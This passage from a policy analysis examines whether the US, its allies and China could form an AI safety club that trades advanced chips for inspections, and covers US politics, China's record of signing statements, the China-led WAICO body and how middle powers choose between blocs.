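The administration has also set a limit on cooperation. Kratsios wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. A conditional club with common rules and an agency to judge compliance is a form of global governance. A two-country bargain might avoid this objection if it had no international secretariat.

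The White House and the foreign ministries ran the Geneva talks, but the Treasury now handles AI alongside tariffs and soybeans. This ties the safety talks to a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, so a quarrel over tariffs could end the talks. But officials who bargain over trade are also the ones who could one day offer chips in exchange for inspections. There is little sign that they want to. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls. Trump and Xi should have another opportunity at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

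### Who in America would make the trade?

Trump's officials disagree about chips, but none of their stated positions amounts to a conditional club. Trump allowed H200 sales in return for a share of the revenue. Bessent wants both a working relationship with Beijing and "proper chip restrictions." He spoke of differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over those restrictions, then played down the disagreement in November. Shortly before the Beijing summit, Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

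Members of Congress who support AI safety law are often hostile to China. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill in January 2025 to ban trade and joint research in AI with China. That September, he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced another that would require developers to submit advanced models for federal testing before release. Together, the bills would give the United States strict rules at home and shut China out.

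The Democrats' victory in the November midterms probably moves Congress further in this direction. Democrats have generally been keener than Republicans to regulate AI companies, but leading Democrats such as Senator Elizabeth Warren also attacked the H200 sales. A Congress that passed safety rules might be less willing to let a president use chips as a reward.

The companies are no more promising as sponsors. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, arguing that export controls hand the Chinese market to Huawei, and its chief executive attended the Beijing and Washington summits. It has no commercial reason to ask that sales depend on a buyer's safety tests. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that DeepSeek was state-controlled and urged restrictions on Chinese models. Anthropic wants to keep the chips away from China. Both would oppose sales even if China met safety conditions.

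The campaign to "pace the frontier", which Amodei's essay and an open letter brought to public attention in September 2026, asks developers to slow down so that safety work can keep up. A slowdown is safer if China joins it, but most of the campaign's main advocates would seek China's participation last. Amodei would keep the chip controls and leave coordination with authoritarian governments until later. Parrack and the AI Futures Project give reasons why the United States could slow down without losing its whole lead, and if they are right, Washington doesn't need Beijing's agreement to start. MIRI is the exception, because its draft treaty cannot take effect without China.

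The campaign did not produce the US–China dialogue, although the announcement followed weeks of public calls for stricter rules. According to Asia Times (2026), Reuters had reported on 21 July, well before Amodei's essay, that the talks were planned. And when Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

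Voters look more flexible than their representatives. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development went more slowly. In a Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey that year, 53 percent favoured friendly cooperation with China, up from 40 percent in 2024. Neither question mentioned concessions to China. A poll that asked whether to sell advanced chips to China in return for inspections would be much more useful, though the answers would probably depend heavily on whether it mentioned the Chinese army.

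### What the allies would accept

America's allies have been readier to include China in safety discussions, and several of them pay more for denial in proportion to their size.

| Government | Approach to China on AI safety | What its firms have at stake in China |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Same legal duties for Chinese and American models | ASML made about 36 percent of its sales there in 2024 |
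| Britain | Invited China to the first AI safety summit | Little in advanced chip manufacturing |
| Japan | Works mainly through the G7 | Tokyo Electron made about two-fifths of its sales there in the year to March 2025 |
| South Korea | Co-hosted the Seoul summit, which China attended | Samsung and SK Hynix make a large part of their memory chips there |
| Taiwan | No official seat beside China in most bodies | TSMC makes about a tenth of its sales there |

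The European Union, acting on its own, has come closest to a conditional club. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer, wherever it is based, must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue and order a model off the market. DeepSeek used the law's term "systemic risk" in the policy it published in December 2026, although that does not prove the law prompted the policy.

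A Chinese developer can therefore earn access to the European market by its conduct. The EU cannot offer it chips, because Europe makes few of the best ones and the Dutch government issues the licences for ASML's machines. The EU also cannot easily stop Europeans from downloading model weights that a company has posted elsewhere.

Britain invited China to its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, despite objections from some British politicians, and China signed the summit's declaration. Britain has stayed close to the United States since then. In February 2025 both countries refused to sign the Paris summit's statement on AI, which China signed. Britain would probably welcome China to talks that the United States had already joined, but it is unlikely to sell China anything that the United States forbids.

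Japan has controlled exports of 23 types of chip-making equipment since July 2023. The rules do not name China, which would make them easier to adapt if China qualified for membership. But relations are poor, and Tokyo is unlikely to argue for rewarding Beijing, which banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users in January 2026 in a dispute over Taiwan.

South Korea is the most exposed ally. American rules govern what equipment Samsung and SK Hynix may send to their factories in China, and in 2025 Washington replaced the companies' standing permission with approvals that last one year. The renewals give Washington leverage over Seoul, and the factories give Beijing leverage as well. A club that promised to end the restrictions would therefore appeal to Seoul.

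Taiwan has less money at stake, since American customers buy most of what TSMC makes. In June 2025 it began requiring licences for exports to Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. Taiwan would object to admitting China for political reasons. China would refuse to join as Taiwan's equal, and Taiwan would fear that the United States and China might make decisions about its factories without it.

A conditional club could also divide the allies by distributing the gains unevenly. Chips soon go out of date, but a lithography machine helps China make its own chips for many years, which permanently weakens the club's leverage. A careful club would therefore sell China chips but not the machines. Nvidia would regain a market and the US Treasury might collect a quarter of the proceeds, while ASML and Tokyo Electron would keep losing sales. The Dutch and Japanese governments could reasonably ask for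 a share before they agreed.

### Terms that could outlast a president

The next president could abandon an American promise to China unless Congress had written it into law. Iran accepted limits and inspections under the 2015 nuclear agreement, and Trump withdrew in 2018 even though inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. A formal treaty would be harder to abandon in practice, but it needs the votes of 67 senators.

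A bargain that the two governments sign in 2027 would have to survive the US presidential elections of 2028 and 2032 to last until the middle of the next decade. If each incoming administration has a 60 percent chance of keeping it, the chance that both do is 36 percent. That is below the 50 percent China needed in the earlier example, where access was worth 100 and joining meant giving up 50. If each has a 90 percent chance, the chance that both keep it is 81 percent.

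The terms that both Biden and Trump have accepted are the best evidence of what belongs in the 90 percent group, because the two agreed on little else.

| Term | Biden | Trump's second term | Chance of surviving a change of president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks about AI risks | Yes, once | Yes | Good |
| Human control over nuclear decisions | Yes | Apparently, within a broader understanding | Good |
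| Channel for AI incidents | No | Yes | Good, if officials have used it by then |
| Exchange of testing practices | Only in general terms | Expected | Fair, if it excludes methods that improve models |
| H200 sales without safety conditions | No | Yes | Poor |
| Data-centre inspections in both countries | No | No | Poor without a law |
| The best chips in return for safety | No | No | Very poor without a law |

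The terms most likely to last are those that require neither side to give up technology, but a club built on them would commit its members to very little. Members could still make it more useful without adding terms on chips. They could agree on what counts as an incident, name the officials to contact when one occurs, and have each government require its developers to report incidents within hours. An American president could hardly call that a concession to China, and a successor who wanted to withdraw would have to explain why the country should stop receiving the warnings.

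Any arrangement that involves chips needs Congress to act. A law could let the Commerce Department license better chips only while an independent body certified that China was meeting published conditions. That would bind both a president who wanted to sell chips for revenue and one who wanted to refuse even if China complied. But in December 2026, Congress was discussing how to tighten the controls, and no prominent group in Washington was asking for such a law.

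## Would China join, and which club would other countries choose?

Even if Congress passed such a law, China would have to want what the law offered. Beijing has not said what terms it would accept for joining an AI safety club, so outsiders can only infer them from what it has signed, refused and built for itself.

### What China has signed

| Statement | What it asked of governments | China | United States |
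|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, The Hague, February 2023 | Broad principles for responsible use | Signed | Signed |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Cooperation on the risks of frontier AI | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Work towards shared thresholds for severe risks | Did not sign | Signed |
| Military AI, Seoul, September 2024 | More detailed steps, with human control over nuclear decisions | Did not sign | Signed |
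| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed | Did not sign |
| Military AI, A Coruña, February 2026 | Principles for military use | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Voluntary cooperation on access and trustworthy AI | Signed | Signed |
| G20 innovation ministers, September 2026 | Pro-innovation policy and training for workers | Agreed | Agreed |

China has signed the general texts but not the more detailed ones. Of the eight texts, the Seoul ministerial statement is the most like a club's rules. According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work out when a model's abilities would pose severe risks, for example by helping someone make a chemical weapon or by evading human oversight. China took part in the summit but did not sign the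 statement, although the Chinese company Zhipu accepted the separate company commitments that week.

China may have had reasons other than detail for declining the military text of September 2024, which called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two months later in Lima, Xi Jinping accepted much the same principle in a bilateral statement with President Biden. Beijing may have objected to something else in the longer text, or it may prefer to settle such matters with Washington as an equal. Eight statements are too few to determine the reason.

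### Principles, and an exception to them

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 lists six principles: benefiting the people, respect for sovereignty, development, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation. The list includes safety, but it also includes sovereignty, which in Chinese diplomacy means that each state chooses its own rules. That principle would be hard to reconcile with allowing foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

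Beijing also objects to exclusive groupings. After ten governments signed Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration in November 2026, China's foreign ministry repeated that AI belongs to all humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed blocs in it (Science and Technology Daily, *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*). *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), by a Chinese-led group of experts, proposes a safety framework centred on the United Nations. It also describes other countries' export controls as "zero-sum" and argues that they have not stopped AI from spreading.

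China has begun preparing its own export controls. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft would cover installing a restricted model abroad, but not access to it through a website, app or programming interface. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get a simplified licence. The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

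The draft is much narrower than the American chip controls, but it suggests that Beijing objects more to being denied technology than to the practice of denying it to others. Foreign customers could use a restricted Chinese model on a Chinese company's servers, and the company could cut them off. The licence for open-source exports could also be useful to a club, because even a simplified licence gives an official a chance to refuse before a company publishes dangerous weights. None of the domestic rules described earlier clearly does that.

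### Inspectors

China has never publicly agreed to let foreigners inspect its AI. It has let inspectors into chemical plants and into some civilian nuclear facilities that it chose itself, as recognised nuclear powers are allowed to do. It has refused to join American and Russian talks on limiting nuclear weapons, saying that its arsenal is far smaller. In July 2024 it suspended its own arms-control talks with Washington over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

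If AI followed the same pattern, Beijing might open civilian data centres to a body it helped to run, keep military ones closed, and halt visits during an unrelated dispute. The argument about being the smaller power would also apply, because China, with a fifth of the computing power, may gain more from its rival's uncertainty about what it has.

From this record, China's terms would probably include:

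- a founder's say in the rules, or something close to it
- no test of a member's political system
- the same inspections for American companies as for Chinese ones
- chip sales that follow from compliance, without a separate political decision
- benefits for developing countries, which Beijing wants to represent
- no recognition of Taiwan as a state

The certification scheme proposed by Trager and colleagues comes closest to one China might join, although certification would not guarantee it any chips. MIRI's draft treaty would give China a veto but would require the most inspection. A version of Chips for Peace limited to democracies would exclude China from the start.

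### Does Beijing mean what it says about safety?

MIRI collected encouraging statements from Chinese officials and scientists. In 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN, said people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments" and called for evaluating AI throughout its life cycle. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that reckless competition among countries would produce a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction.

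Chinese officials at this level rarely improvise, and China's domestic guidance on loss of control has grown firmer each year, so the speeches are harder to dismiss as meant only for foreigners. But MIRI wants a treaty with China, which gives it a reason to collect hopeful statements, and its memo includes no statement accepting inspection or a limit on Chinese training.

On the sceptical reading, China gives up nothing by making such statements and benefits in several ways. They make it look responsible, support its case against chip controls, and can start long negotiations while Chinese chips improve. Speeches cannot settle which reading is right, because a government would be likely to give them whether or not it was sincere. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Beijing is sincere, and that a sincere government would give such a speech 95 percent of the time and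 an insincere one 90 percent. Hearing the speech should then raise the observer's estimate to about 51 percent.

Opening one large data centre to inspectors would be far more informative. Suppose a sincere government would do it 40 percent of the time and an insincere one 5 percent. If the chance that the government is sincere starts at 50 percent, opening the centre raises it to 89 percent. A refusal lowers it only to 39 percent, because even a sincere government has military reasons to refuse.

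| Main motive | What China would probably do | What it would probably avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a catastrophe | Bind its own companies first; report a Chinese accident without being asked | Letting companies publish weights that its own tests had flagged |
| Status | Host meetings and sign joint texts | Duties that a foreigner could check |
| Chips | Accept checks in proportion to the chips on offer | Keeping those duties after sales stopped |
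| Delay | Agree to talks with no date for a decision | Any limit that applies during the talks |

*Inferences, not findings. A government can have several of these motives at once.*

A conditional club can work with a government that mainly wants chips, but not with one that mainly wants delay. Washington could test whether Beijing mainly wants delay by proposing an interim rule. Until the new AI dialogue agreed on something better, both governments would stop their companies from publishing the weights of any model that scored above a set level on a hacking test. Chinese companies publish more of their best models than American ones do, so the rule would restrict them more. Acceptance would be good evidence that Beijing was not mainly seeking delay, but refusal might only mean that it thought the rule unfair.

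### The organisation China built

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

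By November WAICO had 38 founding members and was still preparing for full operation (EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026)). China became the first to ratify the agreement establishing WAICO on 6 November, when its legislature approved it (text in 北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026)).

The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in June that China welcomed all parties (Zhao, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*, 2026). An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), criticised the organisation for leaving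 out the United States despite having "World" in its name, but by Wang's account the United States could apply to join.

WAICO seems to have little power. Its main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make systems work together and support open-source AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states. Its objectives include promoting safe and ethical AI, but official accounts mention no duty to test models, report accidents or admit inspectors.

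海口网's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), relaying China's state broadcaster, described WAICO as a platform for exchange. It said membership would not affect a country's dealings with others or put "unnecessary" limits on its AI. WAICO's three priorities, in order, are helping developing countries build up their AI, matching countries that need technology with those that have it, and supporting the United Nations' role in governing AI. A year earlier, a Chinese diplomat had said the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

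Harmonised standards could one day include safety tests. For now, WAICO asks little of any member, China included.

### Where WAICO fits

A month before the founding, Guey and colleagues compared WAICO's proposed design with 14 other AI bodies and agreements. They scored how open each was, how much of its machinery existed, and how much weight its founding text gave to various principles, with 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. They then calculated

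orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scored +2 on orientation, the UN's new AI dialogue and scientific panel 0, the network of AI safety institutes −1 and the EU's AI Act −2. No existing organisation was both open to every state and oriented like WAICO. The only match was China's 2023 declaration on AI governance, which WAICO is meant to turn into an organisation. WAICO scored 1 out of 5 on institutional machinery, tied for lowest with two declarations. The July agreement has since added decision procedures and a defined membership.

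The result depends on subtracting safety from development, which treats the two as alternatives even though a body can pursue both. WAICO could have scored +2 with full marks on all three positive principles, full marks on safety and none on rights. The score therefore doesn't establish that WAICO neglects safety, and China's action plan does mention safety.

The paper has other limits, most of which it acknowledges. It assesses WAICO from a founding statement, while several of the cases WAICO is compared with had negotiated legal texts. Nobody tested whether other people would give the same scores, and the 15 cases are drawn from more than a hundred. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, though the scores are public and anyone can redo the scoring.

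They also predicted that WAICO's members would come mostly from developing countries outside the Western-led bodies, that WAICO would set no political condition, and that few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI. All three predictions seem to hold so far, though Brazil and Serbia belong to both organizations.

### What the two groups offer

| | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
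| Main attraction | Training, help with using AI, a say in a new organisation | American chips and AI, investment in supply chains |
| What members give | Little that is publicly known | Cooperation on protecting technology and supplies |
| Safety duties | None known | None |
| Main weakness | China has few advanced chips to spare | American policy changes quickly |

At the conference that followed the signing, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, regional centres for applying AI, and a Chinese weather-warning system in 30 countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If only WAICO's other 37 members shared the training places, each would get about 27 a year, enough to help a small ministry but not to build an AI industry.

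China's most valuable offer is its open-weight models, but non-members can use those too, so a country that left WAICO would lose little. Pax Silica's members have more to lose, because Washington can refuse to sell them chips.

WAICO has a better claim to represent the world. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and said the next day that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He had said much the same in Geneva on 6 July, when the UN opened its own dialogue on AI governance. Between the two events, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body, funded by industry, to vet frontier models before they reached the American market. The Geneva Graduate Institute counts WAICO, the UN dialogue, Hassabis's proposal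 and Pax Silica as four rival models of governance that other countries had to weigh within two weeks.

### How five governments have chosen

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) calls middle powers caught between Washington and Beijing "technological swing states". Most try to deal with both. A September report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which Science and Technology Daily cites with approval, found many middle powers "joining everything".

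**Kazakhstan** has joined both groups. Радио Азаттык's *Pax Silica или WAICO* says it is the only country to have done so and that, by some accounts, it is under pressure to choose. Voronoi's *The AI Cold War* (2026) says that a handful of states had joined both, but it also listed Vietnam as undecided four weeks after Vietnam signed. An Associated Press story, published by Fortune as *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026), found that Kazakhstan was gaining investment from both sides while in a "very precarious spot".

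**India** joined Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration. It has more reason than most countries to distrust China, and it banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps after a deadly border clash in 2020. Yet in January 2025 its technology minister said India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers, so the government is open to Chinese AI even when it keeps out Chinese companies.

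**Indonesia** signed the Seoul ministerial statement in 2024 and helped found WAICO in 2026. Chinese companies control about three-quarters of its capacity for refining nickel, a metal used in batteries, according to the research group C4ADS, so a full break with China would be ruinous. A denial club would still need Indonesia's help. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that a Shanghai company had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Jakarta data centre. The American rule of November 2026 targets this kind of rental, but it is much easier to enforce if the Indonesian government cooperates.

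**Brazil** also belongs to WAICO, and in 2025 it hosted the summit where the BRICS group of emerging economies issued a statement on AI governance. China is its largest trading partner. But Brazil has some of the world's largest rare earth reserves, which Pax Silica's members want as an alternative to China's, so it can expect offers from Washington without first leaving WAICO.

**The United Arab Emirates** has come closest to cutting off China for the sake of AI. Its leading AI company, G42, sold its stakes in Chinese companies and began removing Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. The Emirates have since joined Pax Silica, where the Gulf states contribute energy and capital, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon*. In July 2026 the United States relaxed its chip controls for the Emirates after their support in the Iran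 conflict, according to a headline that ran beside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. If the headline is right about the reason, the United States relaxed the controls to reward military alignment, not for reasons of AI safety.

Even so, the break was limited. The Emirates stayed in BRICS and kept trading with China, and their phone networks still use Huawei equipment. Neighbouring Saudi Arabia had joined neither group by late August, according to Voronoi.

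### Would they cut off China?

A government without frontier AI of its own should accept an exclusive club if

chance that access lasts × value of access > value of the Chinese links it gives up

Suppose American chips and models are worth 100 to a government and have a 60 percent chance of staying available, so their expected value is 60. Removing Chinese equipment from the data centres that hold those chips might mean a loss of 20, which would be worth accepting. Also giving up Chinese open-weight models, Chinese telephone equipment and membership of WAICO might raise the total loss to 80. The government should then refuse unless it thinks the access has more than an 80 percent chance of lasting.

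Few governments are that confident in Washington. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer called Pax Silica good and overdue but doubted that the United States should make countries choose, because Trump's policies "might not have staying power". The H200 sales also weaken Washington's case.

Domestic politics can make choosing a side even harder. A photograph published with *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026) shows protesters marching against Pax Silica in Manila in August. The essay argues that Southeast Asian countries can keep dealing with both powers if they organise themselves better. Experts in AsiaOne's *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) were less hopeful and thought countries might be running out of time to choose freely.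 Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* observes that Japan and South Korea joined Washington's framework despite growing distrust, because middle powers had built no framework of their own.

Most non-aligned governments would probably accept a duty to guard American chips, including against Chinese customers renting computing power, if they got enough chips in return. Few would accept a general break with China. The narrower duty would still help a denial club considerably, since chips are what it most needs to control, but it would not stop those countries from using Chinese models or supplying China with minerals.

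A conditional club would be easier for other countries to join. Its rules on testing and training would impose little burden on a country where nobody trains frontier models, and governments outside the American alliance system have shown some interest. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates signed the Seoul ministerial statement on risk thresholds. These governments would be much less willing to accept import bans of the kind Trager and colleagues suggest if the bans applied to Chinese goods.

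If China refused the club's terms, members would still have to keep advanced chips from it, so the club would ask much the same of Indonesia as a denial club would. But Indonesian officials could tell China which published conditions it had to meet to end the restriction.
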